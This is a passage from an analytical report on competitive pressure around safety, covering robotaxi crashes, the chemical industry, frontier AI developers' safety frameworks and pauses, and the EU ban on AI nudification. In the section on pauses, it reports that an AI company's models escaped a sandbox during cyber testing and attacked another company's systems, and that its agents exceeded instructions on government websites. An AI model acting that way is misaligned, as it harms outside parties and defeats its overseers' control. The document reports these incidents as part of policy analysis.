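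News coverage may also keep people worried after the danger has fallen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the six months before Cruise's suspension with the six months after. Its media-based measure of risk rose by 0.37 standard deviations because the press was writing more about Cruise, while the company's collisions in official records fell to almost none. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of events tested. Still, someone who followed the news could have concluded that robotaxis were becoming more dangerous just as Cruise's driverless cars left the road.

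### The chemical industry after Bhopal

The chemical industry has a longer record of one company's accident harming other companies. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the US industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, to improve the industry's poor public image.

Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that accidents at one US chemical company hurt the share prices of others, and that this harm increased after a major crisis in the industry and decreased after Responsible Care began. A disaster can apparently make investors more sensitive to later accidents, including those at companies that had nothing to do with it. The Tempe and Cruise crashes were far less severe than Bhopal, so their mild consequences for rival companies may be a poor guide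 to the effects of a catastrophe.

The later decrease doesn't prove that chemical plants became safer. King and Lenox (2000) found that companies could take advantage of Responsible Care, and concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties. A company could join, benefit from the industry's better reputation and do little to improve its own plants. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treated this free riding as a general problem, because the whole industry often suffers when one company fails to regulate itself.

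The industry replied that it had since modernized the programme and added mandatory security measures with outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). King later took a more favourable view, reporting in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also thought Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by making the public less worried.

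However, a programme can reassure the public without reducing the danger. If it admits companies without checking them, its reputation protects careless companies too, and customers lose one way to tell them from careful ones. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's voluntary standards carry the same risk.

### What keeps the blame on one company?

The best-tested way for a company to avoid blame for a rival's accident is to be visibly different from that rival. Longoni and colleagues showed that people generalize less from one system's failure when they learn that systems differ, although they tested this with benefit calculations, not cars. After the Tempe crash, reporters quickly found that most companies put two people in each test car, but AAA's survey suggests that fear of self-driving cars rose anyway. The difference in crew sizes may have mattered to officials and specialists without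 reaching most of the public. In Wuhan, neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the outage by late July, so other companies could not show that their cars were free of the same fault.

Experiments also give some support to the idea that blame stays with one company when people can identify a human decision behind the failure. Participants generalized less from failures by people and brands than from failures by algorithms, though these studies did not test the effect of naming a responsible manager. In Manoli and colleagues' second study, people still generalized when the AI had a name, so a product name alone probably won't keep the blame on one company.

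It also matters which person gets the blame. In Tempe the obvious person to blame was the operator, who had no say over how many people Uber put in each car. If the public blames someone like her, rivals escape blame, but so do the managers whose decisions made the accident more likely. Cruise's leaders were easier to blame because they had decided how to present the crash to officials.

Concealment seems to have helped keep the blame on Cruise, but that is an inference from one case. The California DMV could punish Cruise for misrepresenting its safety without deciding that all robotaxis were dangerous. Volkswagen is a clear counterexample, because its German rivals also lost sales after it deceived regulators. Buyers may have suspected other companies were hiding the same thing. Concealment probably isolates a company only if its rivals can show they have been honest.

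The cases also suggest that it matters whether a regulator can act against one company. California stopped Cruise and Arizona stopped Uber without stopping Waymo. But China could also restrict Baidu separately, and it reportedly froze new permits for every company first. To target a penalty, officials need both the power to suspend one company and an understanding of what went wrong. The California DMV had seen the full video of Cruise's crash before it acted, whereas Chinese officials reportedly imposed their freeze before finishing their review of the industry.

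## Have frontier AI developers loosened their safety rules because of rivals?

Sometimes they have, but there is more evidence about what developers promise than about how carefully they test and release their models. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements, citing its competitors' conduct as one reason. Google reportedly accepted more risk after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several developers have shortened safety tests or published safety reports late, but they gave reasons other than competition. Developers have also copied one another's precautions, and in late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back training.

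### Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to most of the public. CNBC reported that about two weeks later Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because mistakes would do more damage to its reputation.

Google's position had changed by 20 January 2023, when The New York Times described an internal presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products and to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February. Before the public launch in March, some of Google's reviewers judged that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm, according to a Bloomberg investigation that April. The head of the review team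 passed the assessment to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch and labelled the product an experiment.

This is good evidence of competitive pressure. Google changed its approach within weeks of a rival's move, and a company document recorded the change. Google did not publicly give ChatGPT as the reason, but Dean's remarks in December make a coincidence unlikely. However, Google changed a judgment about its products, not a published rule, because no frontier developer had a safety framework yet. Its reviewers also worried about false and harmful answers, which are much less serious than the catastrophes that later frameworks address. Haste also hurt Google. A Bard demonstration contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

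Anthropic says it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI set off a race a few months later anyway. That experience may have contributed to Anthropic's later doubts about pausing alone.

### Clauses about competitors

The best-known competitor clause is in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe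 harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update included Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Critics of such clauses fear a race to the bottom. OpenAI's last condition prevents the simplest version, in which two developers take turns lowering their safeguards below each other's. But one reckless developer could still lower the standard for every developer with such a clause, because each could drop to just above the least careful company in the field.

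The condition about overall risk has a similar weakness. Suppose one company's unsafe release creates a 10% chance of disaster, and each of four competitors would add one percentage point by relaxing its own safeguards. Each competitor could reasonably call its contribution small, but together they would raise the chance to 14%.

OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. A group of its own safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. An independent commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it doesn't fully specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

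Anthropic adopted a competitor clause before OpenAI did. Its first framework, in September 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The table compares that version with other developers' frameworks from 2025. The dates matter because companies often revise these documents.

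| Developer and version | How a rival's conduct could matter | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones | It would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None in the clause itself |
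| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the highest danger level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack | Meta judges what counts as unique |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The four conditions above |
| xAI, August 2025 | The framework sets numerical limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, that do not depend on rivals | xAI can revise the limits |

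Google's wording is the broadest, because it could make any of the company's precautions depend on what others do. The argument behind it has some force for misuse but much less for accidents. Stopping criminals from misusing one model protects society less if they can use a competitor's instead. But a developer that loses control of its own model causes harm it could have prevented, however careless its rivals are.

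Meta's framework does not explicitly allow it to relax its safeguards, but its definition of danger could have the same effect. Once a rival has released a model that helps attackers just as much, Meta can argue that its own model no longer gives them anything they could not get elsewhere. It would not have to announce an adjustment, because its rule would not have changed. OpenAI's clause is more transparent, even though it attracted more criticism.

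### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The original version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a third version, which separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry.

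Anthropic provides the clearest case of a frontier developer loosening a written safety rule and naming its rivals as a reason. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

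Anthropic also gave other reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and one company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements. A company with no rivals would also have struggled with testing and security. So competition probably wasn't the whole explanation, although it best explains why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause instead of just improving its tests.

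Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn. The new policy added regular public reports on risk, a published plan of safety goals and, in some circumstances, outside review. Chris Painter of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, told Time he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever reaching a point where the company had to stop.

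Painter's worry is reasonable, and better reporting doesn't remove it, because a developer can tell the public that a model is dangerous without being obliged to stop training it. But the old promise also depended on Anthropic's willingness to keep it even if that hurt its business. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has since trained any model that the old policy would have stopped.

The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic thinks it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can be safer the further ahead it is. But it is hard to tell who leads when developers are only months apart and keep their best models private. If several companies adopted this rule and each thought it was slightly behind, none would have to delay.

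### Shorter tests and late reports

A competitor clause permits a developer to relax its safety rules, but doesn't show that it has done so. For that, we would need evidence that the developer tested a particular model less, protected it less well, or released it when it would previously have waited. If OpenAI ever uses its clause, there should be a public record, because the company has to announce any adjustment. OpenAI's 2026 statements about slowing down cite its Preparedness Framework as a reason for caution, not as permission to relax.

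OpenAI said in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about its legal duties, that it would continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks, including where its own practices go beyond the law.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also each loosened a written safety rule without using a competitor clause or attributing the change to competitors. In the same April 2025 update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers and said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. To stay in the framework, a risk had to be severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, among other criteria. The following month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to its newest model, so that the standard no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the relevant systems.

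There is more evidence of competitive pressure on testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess some recent models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources linked the shorter tests to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of its rivals. The Decoder noted that OpenAI updated its framework shortly after these reports appeared.

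OpenAI's explanation was that testing had become more efficient. It had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and its experts still carried out slower "deep dives". Some of those releases did not involve a major new training run, and a modest update may well need less testing than a new model. But automation mainly speeds up the search for problems that developers already know to look for, and the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that other problems take time to find.

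The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives wanted to launch GPT-4o in May 2024 before Google's annual developer conference, and that this left the safety staff little time to test it. If that account is right, a rival's schedule limited OpenAI's safety testing. The account comes from unnamed insiders, though, and a company might rush a launch to get publicity without changing its general view of risk.

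Developers have also released models before publishing the safety reports that usually accompany them. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on it about three weeks later. On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI promised in its framework update to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier release. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety report about six weeks later.

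These lapses came within four months of one another, so developers may have been copying each other. A company that saw a rival delay its report without penalty might have concluded that punctuality didn't matter. But none of the three gave a rival's behaviour as a reason, and each could have been late for its own reasons. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor, but outsiders can't check until after people have started using the model.

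Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. They may have been sincere, but their employers compete with xAI and stood to gain if customers saw it as careless.

### Copying precautions

Developers have copied each other's safety practices as well as each other's products. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in 2023, and OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with frameworks that had the same basic structure. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI did much the same for one of its products in July. Both companies were responding to similar advances in their models, so OpenAI might have done this even if Anthropic had not.

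Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the strategy of encouraging such imitation a "Race to the Top". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei describes using recruitment for this purpose. When someone rejects another company's offer and joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell that company why. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

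A careful company could influence its rivals this way without an accident or a new law. However, the evidence is the account of an executive whose company benefits from the story, and he does not name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, added that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also argued that Anthropic encourages others to race for more powerful AI by racing too. If so, its rivals may copy both its precautions and its speed.

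A better-documented example came in September 2026. Amodei published an essay asking developers to slow down, and said Anthropic would give independent evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and much the same access as its employees, and let them publish what they found. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within about a day Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied only that "Dario is right".

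OpenAI's promise is good evidence that one company influenced another towards more caution, because it came just after a rival's move and referred to that move. But Altman had not yet said how OpenAI would carry out the promise, and admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind.

Amodei also asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety without legal risk. That autumn, Altman similarly said that shifting focus to safety would require sacrifices but be worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Both men described competitive pressure and said they wanted to resist it.

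### Pauses in training

OpenAI held back its most capable models several times in 2026, each time because of something its own models had done or might be able to do. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, its models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted development after the attack became public. In August it said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, and slowed work on it, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the attack and the Critical threshold in the company's framework.

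OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause came two weeks after Amodei's essay, so his example may have made it easier, but OpenAI's own incidents were a more immediate reason.

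OpenAI kept selling new products despite the pause. Four days later it released a model that it rated critical for cybersecurity, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). The two decisions may be consistent, because a finished model may have safeguards that an unfinished one lacks. But the pause was a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than halting all its releases would have been.

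On 30 November 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to make the model's behaviour more reliable and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to safety projects.

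Nine months earlier, Anthropic had argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. That argument is compatible with the delay, because a company can refuse to promise a pause and still choose a short one. But the delay shows that some unilateral restraint was still possible despite competitive pressure.

### How much did Anthropic give up?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also wrote that these developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the pause set Anthropic back by the full six weeks, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

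The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The figure is low because Anthropic delayed one training run while the rest of its research continued.

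If the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, the company loses little of its technical lead, and the delay would be weak evidence that a developer can resist strong competitive pressure. The commercial cost could still be larger, since customers may switch to a rival whose new model comes out six weeks sooner. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though other factors may have moved the price.

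Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. The delays could accumulate over several generations of models.

| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
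|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. All these estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself, and Lifland's also assume that the developer applies the wait throughout that period.

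Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted alone. The difference may roughly indicate how cautious the company thinks it can be while its rivals remain free to go faster. It may also reflect that Anthropic is still experimenting with the idea. Häggström (2026) dismissed 14 days as wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

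Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much a slowdown within the United States could achieve. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes stopping development altogether because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If he is right, American developers would still face pressure from abroad even if they all copied Anthropic.

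### How rivals responded to the delay

OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, but did not match the delay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued for shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and said that its own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

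The proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules, so it would not yet stop anyone from training anything. OpenAI also probably did not draw it up in response to Anthropic's delay, since OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested shared limits the week before.

OpenAI had been moving in this direction for months. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed a letter asking for the ability to slow AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI replied that the world would need to do so "at some point in the future". By September, Altman himself was calling for a slower pace. In the meantime, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and Amodei had published his first essay, so OpenAI's own failures and a rival's example could both have changed its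 position.

By 5 December, no other frontier developer was known to have postponed a training run because Anthropic had. This is weak evidence that rivals would not follow Anthropic, because only five days had passed and companies plan such runs months ahead. No rival had announced that it would speed up to take advantage of the delay, but a company planning to do so would have little reason to say so.

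## Has one AI developer's conduct brought rules on all of them?

One developer's conduct has led to rules for all of them at least once. After people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children, the European Union banned AI systems that produce such images, whichever company builds them. California and New York wrote their laws on frontier AI in response to the technology as a whole. The origin of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is less clear because several plausible causes came within a few months of one another. Developers can also ask for rules on their rivals before anything goes wrong, as Anthropic has done.

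### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, many people were using Grok, which is built into the social network X, to "undress" women in photographs. *Grok’s AI porn must stop* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) reports that others used it to make suggestive images of minors, including a 14-year-old actress. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualized images in less than two weeks (DutchNews, *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps*, 2026). Insurance Journal (2026) put the number of undressed pictures in the thousands. "Sexualized" covers more than nudity, which may explain part of the difference.

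xAI said it had stopped Grok from making deepfakes of real people and had limited images of naked people to paying subscribers, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. Charging for such images may make abusers easier to identify, but it doesn't protect the people in the pictures. In June, Grok was still generating sexualized deepfakes of famous women, as Soares (2026) reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*.

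By mid-January several governments had banned the platform and others had opened investigations, according to the European Parliament's *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026). On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to determine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had fined X under the same law the month before for poor transparency. If the EU had stopped there, its response would have resembled California's suspension of Cruise, which applied to no other company.

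### How the ban got into the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, prohibits a short list of practices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. A briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026), *Digital Omnibus on AI*, does not include a ban on sexual images in its list of proposed changes.

| Date | Step |
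|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus without a ban |
| 15 January 2026 | 57 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) ask for a ban |
| 13 March 2026 | The member states' governments add a ban to their position |
| 18 March 2026 | Two parliamentary committees add one to theirs |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on a text |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament gives its final approval |
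| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

There is good evidence that Grok was the reason for the change. The 57 MEPs, who ranged from the centre-right to the far left, made their request after the backlash against Grok (MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026)). Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said the controversy had shown the need for a longer list of prohibitions. He added that the Act's negotiators had not foreseen in 2023 how fast such images would spread (BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*).

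The preamble to the final law gives a more general reason for the ban, the "widespread use" of AI systems that make intimate images without consent (European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). Its explanation of the ban does not mention Grok, but laws seldom name the company that provoked them, so the omission hardly weakens the case.

Even after the scandal, the ban was not certain. The lead MEPs left it out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Parliament that the Commission was considering a ban (European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*). But she suggested in a written answer that existing laws might be enough (Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*). France and Spain pushed for the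 ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole Omnibus without it, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

The EU might eventually have passed a ban without Grok, because "nudification" apps, which exist to undress people in photographs, were a separate problem and the Commission was already late with a review of the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. But without the outcry over Grok, it is hard to explain why governments and MEPs both added a ban within about ten weeks of it. A bill amending the Act also happened to be before them already. Otherwise, they would have needed a new proposal from the Commission.

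Another part of the Omnibus gives the Commission power to supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X fits that description closely, but the provision was not a response to Grok, because the Commission had proposed it in November, before the scandal.

### Whom the ban binds

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026) quotes the new articles in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

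In the EU, a company may not offer a system intended to make such material. It also may not offer a general-purpose image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such material. The preamble suggests filters, training the model to refuse, and ways for people to report abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the chance of abuse, including abuse by people who bypass them with little technical work. A company that learns of such a workaround must take reasonable steps to correct it.

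Users break the law only if they set out to make the forbidden material. Someone who uses a badly protected image generator for ordinary pictures does nothing wrong, and neither does someone who gets a nude image by accident.

The ban is in some ways much broader than the conduct that prompted it. It applies to every provider, including the makers of stand-alone nudification apps, which may fall outside the Digital Services Act (Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification but Key Challenges Remain*). Lawmakers seem to have acted when they did because of Grok, but to have set the ban's scope to address the wider problem of nudification. The Xiaomi crash similarly drew attention to risks that were common among Chinese carmakers.

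In another way the ban is narrower, because it does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if their intimate parts are hidden and nothing sexually explicit is happening. Soares mentions AI images of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, and the ban would probably not cover such images. Grok could therefore comply with the ban and still produce some of the images that people found degrading.

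### What the ban costs careful developers

Markéta Gregorová, an MEP who worked on the Omnibus, told Soares that most AI providers already had measures against such images, so the cost to them would be "minimal". She was defending her own law, but her reasoning is sound. A company that blocks these images is already paying for filters, so the ban mainly removes any advantage rivals get from not having them.

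The rules still create some new work for careful companies, which may have to prove that their safeguards work and keep improving them as other companies' safeguards improve. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million. Even a developer that has never had a complaint therefore has a reason to document its safeguards thoroughly.

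Developers that release their models for anyone to download may have the hardest time complying, because they cannot watch what people do with a downloaded model or stop someone from removing its protections. In April, before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could go too far for such models, and argued that providers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse. The final preamble partly addresses this concern, since corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system in question, taking into account how the developer released it. Regulators will still have to decide what is reasonable for a model that is already on thousands of private computers.

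On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta for information about nudification apps that people might find through their services (European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, not the ban, but they still meant that companies other than xAI had to account for their part in spreading the technology.

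Enforcement may also be uneven. The EU's AI Office will supervise systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, including most frontier developers' own chatbots. National authorities will handle most stand-alone apps built on somebody else's model. But in June only eight of the 27 member states had named an authority to supervise AI, Soares reported. In late November, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)).

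That is a serious weakness, because most of the harm comes from small sites, often based outside the EU, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). A small offshore site has less to fear from a European fine than Google or OpenAI does. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found 50, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that put their portraits or biographies beside a link to a nudification tool.

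### State laws about the technology as a whole

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

Both laws are mainly a response to what AI might do, whoever develops it. Neither followed a disaster. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. He worried that future models could help people build weapons or attack infrastructure. Newsom vetoed that bill and asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53's transparency rules on their report.

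The conduct of individual companies may have influenced some of the details. The duty to publish a report on each new model addresses the lapses at Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Wiener added this duty in early July, so the lapses at Google and OpenAI could have strengthened his case, but xAI had only just released Grok 4. Similar lapses at several companies suggest a problem across the field rather than one reckless developer.

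SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may owe more to a single company's conduct. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Eight months later, Wiener introduced the first version of SB 53, and whistleblower protection was one of its main parts. The timing is consistent with OpenAI's conduct having prompted the provision, but employees' freedom to raise concerns matters at every developer, so Wiener could have had reason to include it anyway.

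### What led to the White House Accord?

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord of voluntary commitments with President Trump. The accord's title refers to "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

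OpenAI's conduct is an obvious possible cause of the agreement. Its disclosure about agents on federal government websites came four days before the signing and gave the White House a direct interest in how developers control their models. The disclosure may have sped up the talks or added to the commitments, but it probably did not start the talks, because six large companies and a government could hardly have negotiated an agreement from scratch in four days. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, in July, left much more time for negotiation.

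A general advance in capability would explain the Accord about as well. In August, OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capabilities, and its competitors could expect to face the same problem before long. Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips to the other signatories, also signed, which suggests that the Accord has a broad purpose.

The companies may also have shaped the terms. Earlier in September, Amodei and Altman had promised to open their companies to independent evaluators. The commitment to hire outside auditors was similar, so at least two of the six signatories gave up little beyond what they had already offered. Alarm was also growing inside the industry, as the employees' July letter showed.

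These causes probably reinforced one another, and we can't tell from the dates which mattered most. Drafts of the Accord from before 25 September and testimony from the officials who negotiated it would help. If OpenAI's incidents were decisive, the other five companies took on new duties because of OpenAI's failures.

The table compares what each measure covers with what prompted it.

| Measure | Likely origin | Companies covered | Fit with the conduct or danger |
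|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Mainly one developer, xAI | Every provider in the EU market | Covers many more companies than xAI, but not every kind of degrading image |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The technology as a whole | The largest frontier developers | Require plans and reports for dangers that are hard to define in advance |
| White House Accord | Unsettled | Six signatories | Internal controls suit OpenAI's incidents, but developers that didn't sign have no duties |

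The EU could ban a specific result because people had seen Grok produce it. Companies that already prevented that result had little to change. California and New York were trying to prevent catastrophes that had not happened, so they could not write their rules so precisely. Instead they required documents and reports from careful and careless developers alike. A rule written after one company's misconduct may therefore be fairer to its rivals than one written before any harm occurs, though the EU ban is only one example and came after many people had been harmed.

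### When a developer asks for the rules

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and federal law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

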